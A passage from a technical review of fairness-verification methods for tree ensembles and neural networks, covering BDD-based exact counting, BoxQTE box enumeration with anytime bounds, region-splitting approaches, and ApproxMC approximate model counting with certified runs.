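2. Make a copy of the sum and replace its protected variables with new ones. The copy gives the score of a possible partner b′, which automatically agrees with b on all other features.
3. Subtract the original from the copy.
4. Replace every difference above G with 1 and every other difference with 0, which gives a BDD.
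5. Combine this with a BDD that is 1 only if b and b′ differ in at most d variables.
6. Count the assignments that lead to 1.

Counting is easy once the BDD exists. The share of assignments that lead to 1 is 0 at the terminal node labeled 0 and 1 at the terminal node labeled 1. At every other node, it is the average of the two children's shares. For the loan formula (young AND income) OR (NOT young AND savings), the "income" and "savings" nodes each have a share of one half, so the top node does too. This gives 4 of the eight assignments, as before.

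*Compilation-based explainability of tree ensembles*, a thesis, also explores turning a whole ensemble into a single graph, in order to explain the model's predictions.

### Repairing the exact count

These six steps follow the ExactCount pseudocode as printed by Naik and colleagues, so they give 1 instead of 2 for the two-tree example. If b is the region with score −15, the difference is 85, which exceeds G = 80. If b is the region with score 70, the difference is −85, and the cut at G discards it.

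One necessary repair is to keep differences below −G as well as those above G, and the other is to count regions instead of pairs. To count regions, the program first removes the copied variables from the BDD. For each copied variable, it makes one version of the diagram with the variable set to 0 and another with it set to 1, then joins the two with OR. When no copied variables remain, the diagram is 1 for exactly those regions b that have at least one partner. Removing variables this way is called projection, and counting the regions afterward is called projected counting.

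The earlier example of a protected attribute with five high-scoring and five low-scoring intervals shows why both repairs are necessary:

| Method | Two-tree example | Five high and five low intervals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As printed | 1 | 25 |
| Both signs, no projection | 2 | 50 |
| Projection, one sign | 1 | 5 |
| Both repairs | 2 | 10 |

The two-tree example is too simple to test a program properly, because a program that keeps both signs returns 2 with or without projection. The released program, *Code for "Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles"* (2026), may well differ from the pseudocode, and an example in which some regions have several partners would be a better test of it.

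Both b and b′ must satisfy the ordering constraint, and the program should enforce this on the final BDD. If it instead gave impossible codes a score of 0 at the start, real regions could be paired with them. In the two-tree example, the region with score 70 has the protected code 11, which is one change away from the impossible code 10. At G = 60, the program would wrongly count this pair as a violation because the scores differ by 70.

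### Why the sum gets too large

Diagrams save space only when different paths can share nodes, and summing the trees' outputs tends to prevent this. Suppose there are 20 trees, each testing a different yes/no feature. If each tree adds 0 or 1, the sum has only 21 possible values, and its diagram has 210 test nodes. If the first tree instead adds 0 or 1, the second 0 or 2, the third 0 or 4, and so on, every combination of answers has a different sum. The diagram then has more than a million test nodes and as many end values, although each tree still has only two leaves.

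Boosted trees are closer to the doubling example, because their trained leaf values rarely add up to exactly the same total. Rounding the leaf values makes equal totals more common. With one-test trees, this keeps the diagram fairly small, for the same reason that the table of 20,001 totals stays small. Rounding may not be enough with deeper trees, because two paths can share a node only if the rest of the calculation is the same for both. Their totals so far must match, and the tests already done must leave the trees in equivalent positions.

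ExactCount makes the problem harder by adding all the trees before it subtracts, so the sum includes trees that never test the protected attribute. Those trees cancel out in the subtraction, but only after the program has stored their combined effect. Naik and colleagues report that the summed diagram becomes too large for memory as the trees become deeper or more numerous, so they split the problem up in XCount. XCount also subtracts within each tree before adding, which removes the irrelevant trees immediately.

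### Using a general-purpose counter

Naik and colleagues also translate the problem into conjunctive normal form (CNF), the usual input format for model counters. A CNF formula is a list of clauses that must all be true. Rules about paths through a tree are easy to write this way. For example, "if the input passes through this node and the test succeeds, it passes through the yes child" becomes

NOT node OR NOT test OR yes-child

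Scores are harder to encode, because CNF has no numbers. One solution is to write every leaf value as a binary whole number and express addition as clauses, with extra variables for each digit and carry. This can make the formula much larger than the ensemble.

The extra variables for digits and carries do not affect the count, because the two inputs fully determine them. But a region with five partners b′ would be counted five times, so Naik and colleagues use Ganak, a projected model counter. The user specifies the variables of interest, here those of b, and Ganak counts the distinct values of those variables for which some setting of the rest satisfies the formula.

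Projected counting is generally harder than ordinary counting because each candidate requires its own search. That search is short with a single protected attribute. For example, if the attribute is age and it has 40 thresholds, a region has at most 40 possible partners. With many protected attributes, that number can grow exponentially unless d is small.

Ganak fixes variables one at a time and simplifies what is left. Whenever the formula splits into pieces that share no variables, it counts each piece separately and multiplies the results. For example, (a OR b) AND (c OR d) has 3 × 3 = 9 solutions. Ganak also stores the counts of pieces it has already solved, identifying each piece by a short code. Two different pieces could share a code, so there is a tiny chance of a wrong answer. Tree ensembles probably offer few opportunities to split the formula, because the condition on the total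 score connects all the trees that test the protected attribute.

### What rounding does to an exact count

Naik and colleagues keep three decimal places of every leaf value in all their experiments. An "exact" count is therefore exact only for the rounded model. If the program rounds to the nearest thousandth, each leaf value changes by at most 0.0005. A gap compares two leaves per tree, so with 100 trees it can change by at most

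100 × 2 × 0.0005 = 0.1

At G = 2, rounding affects only pairs whose true gap lies between 1.9 and 2.1. But for the two datasets where Naik and colleagues had to use G = 0.05, the worst-case error of 0.1 is twice G. The actual errors are probably much smaller, because upward and downward rounding mostly cancel. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed, a typical total error for 100 trees is about 0.004.

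A user can bound the true count at G = 2 by counting the rounded model twice, at G = 1.9 and G = 2.1. Every pair with a true gap above 2 has a rounded gap above 1.9, so the count at G = 1.9 is an upper bound. Every pair with a rounded gap above 2.1 has a true gap above 2, so the count at G = 2.1 is a lower bound. If the two counts are close, rounding has little effect on the count for that model.

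## Can exact enumeration give useful bounds before it finishes?

The exact counting methods described so far produce no result if the program runs out of memory or time before finishing. BoxQTE is also designed to give an exact answer, but it works through the input space one block at a time. The finished blocks give guaranteed lower and upper bounds on its fairness measure, which is the share of confident decisions that cannot flip.

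### From paths to boxes

Each block holds the inputs that follow the same path through every tree. Zhao and colleagues call it a box, because it covers one range of values for each feature. The boxes don't overlap, and together they fill the input space.

Their loan model has trees with three, four and two leaves, which makes 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 combinations of paths. Half of these are impossible because, for example, they require a race code that is both below 2 and at least 3. The other 12 are the model's boxes. Six of them contain applicants under 50, all of whom the model approves. The other six contain applicants aged 50 or over:

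| Income | Race code | Score | Decision | Share of input volume |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 300 | 0 or 1 | −0.77 | refuse | 6% |
| 300 up to 600 | 0 or 1 | 0.25 | approve | 6% |
| below 600 | 2 | −0.62 | refuse | 6% |
| below 600 | 3 or 4 | 0.30 | approve | 12% |
| 600 or more | 0 or 1 | 1.30 | approve | 8% |
| 600 or more | 2, 3 or 4 | 0.43 | approve | 12% |

The shares treat income and age as continuous and give the five race codes equal weight.

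Suppose race is the protected attribute, κ = 0.5 and τ = 0. Every older applicant with an income below 600 would get the opposite decision with some other race code. For example, the model approves an applicant with an income of 400 and race code 0, but would refuse the same applicant with code 2. Every point in the first four boxes of the table is therefore a violation. These boxes make up 30% of the volume, so the fairness measure is 0.70. Unlike a single percentage, the boxes also show where the violations occur.

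### Finding the pairs of boxes

Comparing all pairs of boxes by brute force would take too long on a larger model, so BoxQTE uses an SMT solver, which can handle formulas that mix logic with arithmetic. The formula describes two inputs, x and x′, and has four parts:

1. If an input passes all the tests on a path, that tree contributes the path's leaf value, and a path variable records which path it was.
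2. The score of x is far enough from zero for the model's confidence to exceed κ.
3. The scores of x and x′ have opposite signs.
4. The two inputs differ in at least one protected attribute, and by at most τ on every other feature.

(The last part of the printed formula uses "less than τ", which no pair could satisfy at τ = 0. The worked example in the appendix uses "at most".) The solver can add decimals, so BoxQTE doesn't have to turn the leaf values into whole numbers as Ahmad and colleagues do.

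A solution is one pair of inputs, but its path variables identify two whole boxes. BoxQTE can then compute how much of the first box is violating. At τ = 0, this is the part whose non-protected values also occur in the second box. If τ is positive, BoxQTE first widens the second box by τ on both sides of each non-protected feature.

For the box with race codes 3 and 4 and incomes below 600, the solver might first return the box with codes 0 and 1 and incomes below 300 as a partner, so the lower half of the original box's income range is violating. BoxQTE then excludes that partner and runs the solver again, which returns the box with code 2. This second partner covers the full income range, so the whole original box is violating. BoxQTE has to measure the union of the two violating parts because they overlap, and adding their sizes would give 150% of the original box.

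Zhao and colleagues' formula for the violating part is safe when only one attribute is protected, as in their fairness experiments. When sex and race are both protected, it can miss violations. If the partner box contains only one sex and one race, the formula requires both attributes to differ, although a difference in either is enough for a violation.

### Bounds that hold at any moment

BoxQTE runs several tasks in parallel. Some look for boxes with confidence above κ, and each box they find gets its own search for partners. Others look for boxes with confidence of κ or less, which the fairness measure ignores. At any moment, the program knows four volumes:

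- T, the whole input space
- L, the low-confidence boxes found so far
- K, the confident boxes for which the search for partners is complete
- V, the violating part of K

Zhao and colleagues omit the proof of their bounds, but it is short. The measure is the fair confident volume divided by the total confident volume. The fair confident volume is at least K − V, and the total confident volume is at most T − L, so

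measure ≥ (K − V) / (T − L)

Similarly, the violating volume is at least V, so the violating share is at least V / (T − L). This gives

measure ≤ (T − L − V) / (T − L)

Suppose the total volume is 100, and BoxQTE has found a low-confidence volume of 20 and checked a confident volume of 60, of which 6 is violating. The remaining volume of 20 is unresolved. If all of it turns out to be confident and violating, the measure is 54/80 = 0.675, which is the lower bound. If all of it is confident and fair, the measure is 74/80 = 0.925, which is the upper bound. If all of it has low confidence, it drops out of the calculation and the measure is 54/60 = 0.9, which is within the bounds.

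Bounds this wide can still show whether a model meets a fairness requirement. *DeepGemini* suggests that a bank could require a fairness score above 95%. The model in this example would already fail, because its score cannot exceed 92.5%.

Subtracting one bound from the other gives the width of the interval:

width = 1 − K / (T − L)

The number of violations found so far doesn't appear in this formula. The interval narrows only when enumeration checks more confident volume or finds more low-confidence volume.

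### Three ways to speed up the search

BoxQTE searches for partners of the largest boxes first, because each confident box narrows the interval in proportion to its size. In the loan model, the four largest boxes make up 48% of the volume, and one of them is violating. Checking these four gives bounds of 0.36 and 0.88, an interval 0.52 wide. Checking four of the smallest boxes would leave an interval 0.76 wide.

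**Splitting tasks.** Each solution the solver finds adds an exclusion to the formula, and a long list of exclusions slows the solver down. When a task has more than 100 exclusions, BoxQTE splits it into smaller tasks that cover separate sets of solutions, each with only its share of the exclusions.

**Skipping what is already covered.** In the earlier example, the partner with race code 2 covered the whole income range. If the solver had returned it first, the partner with codes 0 and 1 could have added nothing. BoxQTE therefore requires each new x to lie outside the part already known to be violating. (As printed, this condition requires a feature to be both below and above the partner's range. The "and" should be an "or".)

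Zhao and colleagues tested the three techniques by switching them off one at a time, in 15 settings with κ = 0.7 and a tolerance of 10% of each numerical feature's range. The full program finished all 15 within the 600-second limit and took 129 seconds on average. Without splitting, it finished 12 and took 211 seconds on average. Without skipping, it also finished 12 and took 184 seconds on average. These averages understate the slowdown because the unfinished runs stopped at about 600 seconds.

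The two techniques help on different data. For age in the Adult model, skipping cut the time from 203 to 57 seconds, while splitting made almost no difference. For age in the Portuguese bank model, splitting cut it from 319 to 54 seconds, while skipping made no difference. All the unfinished runs were on LSAC, a dataset of American law students.

Taking the largest boxes first hardly changed the total time, which averaged 135 seconds without it, but it made the early bounds much tighter. After 250 seconds of one long run, the interval was 0.014 wide with this ordering and 0.605 wide without it. The run needed roughly another 250 seconds to close the last 0.014, so a user who could accept an error of one or two percentage points could have stopped halfway.

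### Splitting regions until they are provably fair

Researchers had already measured fairness by volume for neural networks, which have no boxes to list. Xie and colleagues' program, DeepGemini, joins two copies of a network so that they share the non-protected inputs but have separate protected inputs. A solver then checks whether the two copies can give different decisions anywhere in a region. If they can't, the whole region is fair and its volume counts towards the score. If they can, or if the solver reaches no answer, the program splits the region in two and checks each half. The fair volume found so far is always a lower bound on the true score.

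The hard part is choosing which feature to cut. Xie and colleagues tried cutting a random feature, the feature with the most influence on the output, and the feature with the most influence on an important neuron, as well as mixing these rules. None was consistently best, and they recommend trying random cuts first. Their networks were small, with four or five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons each.

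*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) replaces the solver with a faster calculation. For each region of the input space, it computes one range guaranteed to contain all the network's outputs for women and another for men. If both ranges are above zero, or both below, every decision in the region is fair. If one is above zero and the other below, every decision flips with sex. Otherwise it splits the region in two. In the paper's small hiring example, the ranges for applicants with interview scores of 4 or 5 are 1.49 to 2.65 for women and 1.0 to 2.36 for men. Both are positive, so *FairQuant* certifies 40% of the input space as fair in one step.

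FairQuant therefore gives lower bounds on both the fair share and the violating share, and subtracting the second bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the fair share. On 25 of the 32 networks that Kim and colleagues tested, this upper bound stayed at a useless 100% because FairQuant proved no region to be violating throughout. One reason is that, after 15 cuts, the program tries up to ten random inputs in a region and stops cutting if it finds a violation, leaving the whole region undecided. On the other seven networks, trained on COMPAS data about reoffending, it resolved the entire input space and found violating shares of 1.8% to 2.7%.

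Zhao and colleagues adapted the splitting approach to tree ensembles to compare it with BoxQTE, and called the result CegarQuant. It uses their SMT formula to test whether a region contains any violation. Finding a violation doesn't show that the whole region is violating, so CegarQuant never counts any volume as violating, and its upper bound stays at 1.

In the loan model, if CegarQuant first cuts the space at age 50, it can prove that the younger half is fair. If it then cuts the older half at an income of 600, it can prove that the richer part is fair too. The lower bound is now 0.70, which is the correct answer, but the program cannot detect this and keeps cutting the remaining 30%, where every piece contains a violation.

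Zhao and colleagues say this approach can provide only lower bounds, but that limit comes from CegarQuant's use of a single test, not from splitting itself. A second test like FairQuant's would settle the remaining 30% at once, because everyone in it would be refused with race code 2 (score −0.62) and approved with code 3 (score 0.30).

### How BoxQTE compared with splitting

Zhao and colleagues ran both programs on the Adult, Portuguese bank, German credit, COMPAS and LSAC datasets. For each dataset, they trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth 3. All runs used κ = 0.5, up to 17 parallel tasks and a 600-second limit. They tested three variants of CegarQuant: one halves a random non-protected feature, one cuts at a random threshold from the trees, and one cuts at thresholds first and then halves.

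The experiment covered 25 settings. Ten compared inputs that were identical apart from one protected attribute, ten allowed a 10% tolerance on the other numerical features, and five involved no protected attribute and tested whether any small change could flip a decision.

| Method | Finished with no tolerance (of 10) | Finished with 10% tolerance (of 15) | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
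| BoxQTE | 10 | 15 | 131 s |
| CegarQuant, halving | 5 | 0 | 495 s |
| CegarQuant, thresholds | 9 | 0 | 228 s |
| CegarQuant, thresholds then halving | 6 | 0 | 499 s |

Most of BoxQTE's lead comes from the settings with a tolerance. Without one, the threshold variant finished nearly as many and was often faster:

| Dataset and protected attribute | BoxQTE | CegarQuant, thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
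| Bank, age | 101.9 s | 63.2 s |
| COMPAS, race | 34.0 s | 11.3 s |
| COMPAS, gender | 33.5 s | 5.1 s |
| Adult, age | 26.4 s | 49.8 s |
| German credit, age | 27.0 s | 44.1 s |
| LSAC, race | 226.3 s | 311.5 s |
| German credit, gender | 31.2 s | unfinished at 600 s |

In the other three settings without a tolerance, changing the protected attribute never flips a decision, and both programs finished in less than a tenth of a second.

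Cutting at thresholds works well without a tolerance because the edges of the violating areas lie on thresholds, but with a tolerance they usually don't. In the earlier example of a model that approves incomes of 300 or more, a tolerance of 100 made incomes from 200 up to 400 violating, and a cut at 300 can't separate those incomes from the rest. For age in the Adult model, the threshold variant ran out of useful cuts after 193 seconds, when it had proved almost none of the input space fair. Early stops like this also lower the variant's average time.

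The count of finished runs also makes CegarQuant look less accurate than it was. For age in the bank model, Zhao and colleagues list the variant that cuts at thresholds and then halves as unfinished, with a final interval 0.08 wide. The true violating share is 8.2%, so with the upper bound fixed at 1, the interval could not have become narrower. The lower bound was within half a percentage point of the right answer.

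There is therefore only modest evidence that BoxQTE is better than splitting for measuring how often a decision depends on a protected attribute alone. Its clearest advantage for this task is that it gives an upper bound, but nobody has compared it with a splitting method for trees that also gives one.

### Certain bounds or a probable estimate

BoxQTE's bounds always hold if the program is correct, whereas an (ε, δ) estimate can miss its stated range with probability up to δ. A user can make δ very small, so this difference often matters less than the kind of precision each method offers.

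The width of BoxQTE's interval is absolute: it equals the share of the volume not yet checked. This is fine for checking whether a model meets a standard such as 95%, but it works poorly for measuring rare violations. In the German credit model, changing age can flip the decision on 0.04% of the volume. If BoxQTE had checked 99% of the volume, its upper bound on the violating share would still have been about 1%. To get within a tenth of the true value, it would have had to check more than 99.996% of the volume, though it did finish this model in 27 seconds. An estimate with ε = 0.1 has a relative precision of a tenth however rare the violations are.

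Naik and colleagues criticise FairQuant as incomplete because it stops after a limited number of steps and leaves the remaining inputs undecided. BoxQTE would eventually resolve every input, so this criticism applies to it only if it runs out of time. Neither team compares BoxQTE with XCount.

### How far enumeration can go

An ensemble of 50 trees of depth 3 has 2^(3·50), or about 10⁴⁵, combinations of paths by the formula in *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019). Most of them must be impossible, since BoxQTE could not have finished otherwise. *OC-space*, which studies verification methods that list the possible combinations of tree outputs, also finds that a full list is often feasible in practice, even though its length can grow exponentially with the size of the ensemble.

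The grid of thresholds gives a tighter upper bound on the number of boxes, because every grid region lies inside exactly one box. Fifty trees of depth 3 contain at most 350 tests. Spread evenly over the six features of the COMPAS data, these tests would make about 44 billion regions. For 100 trees of depth 6, the largest size in Naik and colleagues' experiments, the same calculation gives about 10¹⁸. Real models have fewer boxes because trees often reuse thresholds. However, BoxQTE's work grows with the number of pairs of boxes, which can rise much faster than the number of boxes.

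Zhao and colleagues name scalability as the main thing to improve. They tested only one ensemble size because more or deeper trees did not make their models much more accurate, so their results don't show how quickly running time grows with ensemble size. Even at the size they tested, the LSAC model took up to 557 of the 600 seconds allowed.

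## How does approximate counting by random hashing work?

ApproxMC, the best-known approximate model counter, lists the solutions in a small random part of the input space and scales up that count to estimate the total. Enumeration, by contrast, has to work through the whole space before its answer is final. ApproxMC isn't specific to trees, so Naik and colleagues could run it directly on their CNF encoding of the fairness question.

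### Splitting the solutions with parity constraints

A parity constraint, also called an XOR constraint, requires the number of true variables in some set to be either odd or even. ApproxMC picks the set by flipping a coin for each variable, then flips one more coin to choose between odd and even. Any given solution then satisfies the constraint with probability one half.

Ten such constraints sort the solutions into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, according to which constraints each solution satisfies. (A function that assigns items to cells at random like this is a hash function.) ApproxMC looks only at the cell where all ten constraints hold. If the formula has 1,000,000 solutions, this cell contains on average

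1,000,000 / 1,024 ≈ 977

A SAT solver, which searches for a single solution of a formula, can list that many by excluding each solution it finds and searching again. If it finds 950 solutions, the estimate is 950 × 1,024 = 972,800.

### Why pairwise independence is enough

The estimate is only good if the cell's size is usually close to its average. This would be true if each solution landed in a cell independently of the others, but parity constraints don't achieve that. For example, suppose a formula has two variables and all four assignments are solutions. With probability 1/4, the random set of variables is empty, and the constraint holds for all four solutions or for none. Otherwise it holds for exactly two. If the solutions were independent, it could also hold for one or three.

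However, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1 in both cases. The variance of a total depends only on how each item behaves alone and how each pair behaves together, and knowing that one solution satisfies a parity constraint gives no information about whether another does. Any two solutions differ in at least one variable, and a coin flip decides whether that variable is in the random set and therefore whether the two solutions have the same parity.

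Yang and Meel (2023), in *Rounding Meets Approximate Model Counting*, write out the resulting variance. For C solutions and m constraints it is

variance = (C / 2^m) × (1 − 1 / 2^m)

In the example, the standard deviation is about 31 solutions, or 3.2% of 977.

Pairwise independence gives a weaker guarantee against large errors than full independence. If the solutions were fully independent, the number of solutions in the cell would be more than 10% away from its average about 0.2% of the time. With pairwise independence, the variance guarantees only that this happens at most about 10% of the time. Hash functions with more independence are much harder for a solver to handle. Chakraborty and colleagues tried a method that needs a high degree of independence, and it did not get beyond formulas with 20 variables.

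### How small a cell, and how many repetitions

ApproxMC doesn't know in advance that ten constraints are the right number. It looks for the point at which the number of solutions in the cell first drops below a threshold:

cell threshold = 9.84 × (1 + ε/(1 + ε)) × (1 + 1/ε)²

The threshold grows roughly with 1/ε² because a cell's relative error shrinks with the square root of its size. To halve the error, the solver has to list about four times as many solutions. For a formula with 1,000,000 solutions, the typical outcome is:

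| ε | Cell threshold | Constraints | Average cell size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 72 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.4 | 155 | 13 | 122 |
| 0.1 | 1,299 | 10 | 977 |
| 0.05 | 4,546 | 8 | 3,906 |

If the whole formula has fewer solutions than the threshold, ApproxMC lists them all and returns the exact count. At ε = 0.1, it therefore returns 0 for a tree ensemble with no violating regions and 800 for one with 800 violating regions, provided the solver finishes.

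ApproxMC keeps the earlier constraints whenever it adds more, so the cell can only shrink. This means ApproxMC can find the right number of constraints without trying every number in turn. It can try 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 constraints and then narrow down the range.

A single round can still fail, with a probability of up to 36% under the standard analysis. ApproxMC therefore repeats the round with new random constraints and returns the median of the estimates. The median can be too low only if at least half of the estimates are too low, and too high only if at least half are too high. With nine rounds, the median is wrong only if at least five rounds fail, which has a probability of at most 19%. The median is safer than the average because a single extreme estimate can change the average a lot.

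A sufficient number of rounds is

t = ⌈17 × log₂(3/δ)⌉

which gives 84 for δ = 0.1. The actual program calculates the failure probability of the median directly and needs only 21. When Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, in *A Scalable Approximate Model Counter*, introduced the method in 2013, their formula had 35 in place of 17 and gave 172 rounds.

For a true count C, ApproxMC's guaranteed range runs from C/(1 + ε) to (1 + ε)C, so its lower limit is stricter than XCount's (1 − ε)C. The difference is small at ε = 0.1 but grows with ε. With C = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.8, ApproxMC's lower limit is 555,556, while XCount's would be 200,000.

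### Counting regions instead of pairs

As with Ganak, the count has to be projected onto the variables of the first region, b, because a region with several partners appears in several solutions. If the parity constraints used all the variables, these solutions would fall into different cells, and the estimate would be of the number of pairs rather than the number of first regions.

ApproxMC avoids this by using only the threshold variables of b in its parity constraints, so all the solutions for one region have the same parities and land in the same cell. When the solver finds one of them, it excludes that setting of b with every partner, so the region counts once. This is how ApproxMC does projected counting, and *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) states the guarantee for the projected count.

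It also shortens the constraints, since none of the variables for paths, digits and carries can appear in them.

### Why the solver struggles

SAT solvers are fast mainly because fixing a few variables often forces many others. Long parity constraints rarely allow this, because the solver can deduce nothing from a constraint on 45 variables until it has fixed 44 of them. Writing that constraint as ordinary clauses on the same variables would take 2⁴⁴ of them, or about 18 trillion. ApproxMC therefore uses CryptoMiniSat, a solver that handles parity constraints directly, but longer constraints still slow the search down.

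Parity constraints can be very long for tree ensembles, because each contains half the available variables on average. The largest ensemble in Naik and colleagues' experiments has 4,597 thresholds, so its constraints average about 2,300 variables.

A common remedy is to build the constraints from an independent support, a subset of the variables that is enough to tell all solutions apart. Chakraborty and colleagues report that this subset can be 10 to 100 times smaller than the full set. For violating regions, very few variables can be left out, because neighbouring intervals of a feature differ in only one threshold variable. Omitting that variable would merge two regions whenever both are violating. A different encoding could help more. For example, six binary digits are enough to number the 41 intervals of an age feature with 40 thresholds. Parity constraints on those digits would separate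 the regions equally well, but the formula would need some extra clauses to link the digits to the thresholds.

Summing the leaf values causes a similar problem. Each digit of a binary sum is 1 exactly when an odd number of the digits and carries added in its column are 1, so addition is itself a chain of small parity constraints. The solver usually can't determine whether the score gap exceeds G until it has determined the outputs of most of the trees that test the protected attribute. The random constraints also link thresholds from unrelated features, which makes it harder to handle the formula one part at a time.

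ApproxMC repeats this procedure over many rounds. At ε = 0.1, it has to find 1,299 solutions in each round to establish that one constraint fewer would have been too few, which adds up to about 27,000 solutions over 21 rounds. It must also prove in each round that the final cell contains no further solutions, which may take longer than finding the ones that exist.

*Approximate SMT Counting Beyond Discrete Domains* (2025) applies the same hashing scheme to SMT formulas, the kind BoxQTE uses. With this kind of counter, the leaf values could remain ordinary numbers instead of being encoded as binary digits. Naik and colleagues did not include such a counter in their comparison.

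### Fewer rounds and better constraints

Most improvements to ApproxMC since 2013 have made the solver's searches easier, by reusing information from earlier ones or by shortening the constraints. Yang and Meel instead reduced the number of rounds. They noticed that the standard analysis allows underestimates much more often than overestimates, and that rounding up very low counts prevents many underestimates.

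Suppose a formula has 1,000,000 solutions and ε = 0.8. Fourteen constraints usually leave about 61 solutions, but this time they leave 75. This is above the threshold of 72, so ApproxMC adds a fifteenth constraint, and by bad luck only 15 of the 75 solutions satisfy it. The estimate is 15 × 32,768 = 491,520, which is too low. Yang and Meel's version replaces any count below about 35.2 with 35.2, which raises the estimate to about 1,154,000, within the limits.

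For ε from about 0.41 to 1, rounding lowers the bound on the probability of an underestimate from 36% to 15.7%, while the bound for overestimates stays at 16.9%. At ε = 0.8, the number of rounds falls from 21 to 5 for δ = 0.1, and from 117 to 19 for δ = 0.001. The benefit is smaller for more precise counts. Yang and Meel's bounds imply nine rounds at ε = δ = 0.1, the settings Naik and colleagues used.

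In tests on 1,890 formulas with ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.001, the new version solved 1,202 within the time limit, compared with 998 for the old version. It was 4.7 times as fast on the formulas that both solved. Where an exact count was available, the average error was 0.1, far below the 0.8 that the guarantee allows.

Lei, Takisaka and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Parameter Decision in Approximate Model Counting*, found that the constant 9.84 in the threshold formula mainly kept the proof simple and had no special merit for speed. They worked out which combinations of threshold and rounding value preserve the guarantee, then searched these for the fastest, which made the program 1.65 to 2.46 times faster, depending on ε. They also mention a newer version of ApproxMC that works only for ε above 1. Its estimates may therefore be off by more than a factor of two, which makes them of little use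 for checking a limit on violations.

Other work changes the constraints. Sparse hashing puts fewer variables into each constraint, which makes solving easier but weakens pairwise independence, so the guarantee needs a new proof. *Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (Thornton, 2026) addresses constraints that fail to divide the solutions. If all solutions have the same parity on some set of variables, a constraint on that set keeps all of them or none. Thornton's method first finds a few solutions, then avoids any combination of constraints that fails to split this sample. The variance is never higher than with pairwise independent hashing, so the guarantee still holds. In tests with a single round, the estimates missed the true count less often.

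### What a certificate covers

A guarantee about an algorithm applies to a program only if the program is correct. When Yang and Meel compared estimates with exact counts, four estimates were above the upper limit because of a bug in a program that simplifies formulas before counting. Tan and colleagues built a system that lets a user check a run of ApproxMC without trusting the counter.

Part of the work had to be done only once: they proved the (ε, δ) guarantee in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The rest happens for each run. The checker receives the same random bits as the counter and rebuilds the parity constraints from them. For every round, the certificate then has to establish three things:

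- With one constraint fewer, the cell contains at least as many solutions as the threshold. The certificate lists them, and the checker tests each one.
- With the final number of constraints, the cell contains the solutions listed, and there are fewer of them than the threshold.
- There are no others. A separate, formally verified program checks a proof of this.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a small formula that has 180 solutions, using ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. The run has nine rounds and gives a final estimate of 184. In the first round, the final cell contains 51 solutions, so the certificate needs a proof that there is no 52nd. The checker needs only nine such proofs because it does not have to check how the counter searched for the right number of constraints.

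In a test on 1,896 formulas, the certifying version of ApproxMC counted 1,202 and the ordinary version counted 1,211. The checker confirmed 1,018 (84.7%) of the certifying version's counts and ran out of time or memory on the others. On average, checking took 4.6 times as long as counting. The project also uncovered faults, including an error in how CryptoMiniSat handles parity constraints, slightly biased random bits, and a step in the published proof that holds only for ε up to 1.

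The certificates don't yet cover rounding, sparse hashing or the search for an independent support. This is a substantial limitation, since ApproxMC with rounding and a small independent support solved 1,787 of the same 1,896 formulas.

A valid certificate shows that the program followed the algorithm, but the estimate can still fall outside its limits with probability up to δ. The random bits also have to come from a trusted source. A lender who could choose them might rerun the count until it came out low, so in an audit the regulator should supply them.

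A certificate applies to a given formula and cannot show that the formula correctly encodes the problem. If the encoding compared scores in only one direction, as the printed pseudocode for ExactCount does, the checker would still certify the resulting wrong count.

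## How does XCount combine overlapping counts into one estimate?

ApproxMC struggles with tree ensembles because a single formula has to describe every tree and both inputs. XCount instead compares two fixed settings of the protected attributes at a time, such as two neighbouring age intervals. Each comparison is a smaller problem that a decision diagram can solve exactly. But the same region can turn up in several comparisons, so adding the results would count it more than once. XCount therefore keeps a random sample of all the violating regions found so far and estimates the total from the size of that sample.

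### One subproblem for each pair of settings

A setting specifies one interval for each protected attribute. Suppose an ensemble has 60 thresholds on age, one on sex and four on race, which is coded from 0 to 4. These thresholds divide the three attributes into 61, 2 and 5 intervals, so there are 61 × 2 × 5 = 610 settings.

XCount lists the settings and pairs those that differ in at most d threshold tests. Each ordered pair is a separate subproblem. For (A, B), XCount searches for places where A's score exceeds B's by more than G, and for (B, A) it searches for the reverse. The two subproblems cover gaps in both directions, so XCount avoids the sign error in the printed pseudocode for ExactCount.

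The number of subproblems depends heavily on d and on how many attributes are protected:

| Protected attributes | Settings | Ordered pairs at d = 1 | Ordered pairs with no limit on d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| sex | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| age | 61 | 120 | 3,660 |
| age and sex | 122 | 362 | 14,762 |
| age, sex and race | 610 | 2,786 | 371,490 |

At d = 1, a setting has at most five partners: two neighbouring age intervals, the other sex and two neighbouring race codes. With no limit on d, it has 609. If each subproblem took a tenth of a second, the 2,786 pairs at d = 1 would take under five minutes, and the 371,490 pairs with no limit would take more than ten hours. Running subproblems in parallel shortens the total time but doesn't change how fast the number of pairs grows.

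Half of this work seems unnecessary, because the score differences for (B, A) are those for (A, B) with the sign reversed. A program could compute them once and select both the values above G and those below −G.

### From two settings to a BDD

For each pair, Naik and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. Prune every tree twice, once for each setting. The setting fixes the answer to every test on a protected attribute, so the program replaces each such test with the branch that the answer leads to.
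2. Convert the pruned trees into ADDs, the diagrams with numbers at the ends of their paths, and subtract each tree's second version from its first.
3. Add up these differences over all trees.
4. Replace every total above G with 1 and every other total with 0.

The resulting BDD no longer contains the protected attributes. It is 1 for exactly those combinations of the other features where the first setting's score is higher by more than G.

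In the two-tree example, one pair compares protected values below 3 with values from 3 up to 4. At G = 80, this pair's BDD has one solution, in which the second feature is below 2 and the scores differ by 85.

Subtracting tree by tree saves the most work at d = 1, where the two settings differ in a single test, such as whether age is below 35. A tree that doesn't contain that exact test gives the same result both times and drops out, even if it tests age at other thresholds. If an ensemble has 100 trees and only six test age at 35, the sum involves six trees. A 20-year-old and a 70-year-old get different answers to most age tests, so comparing them involves most of the trees that use age. Raising d therefore makes the subproblems harder and more numerous.

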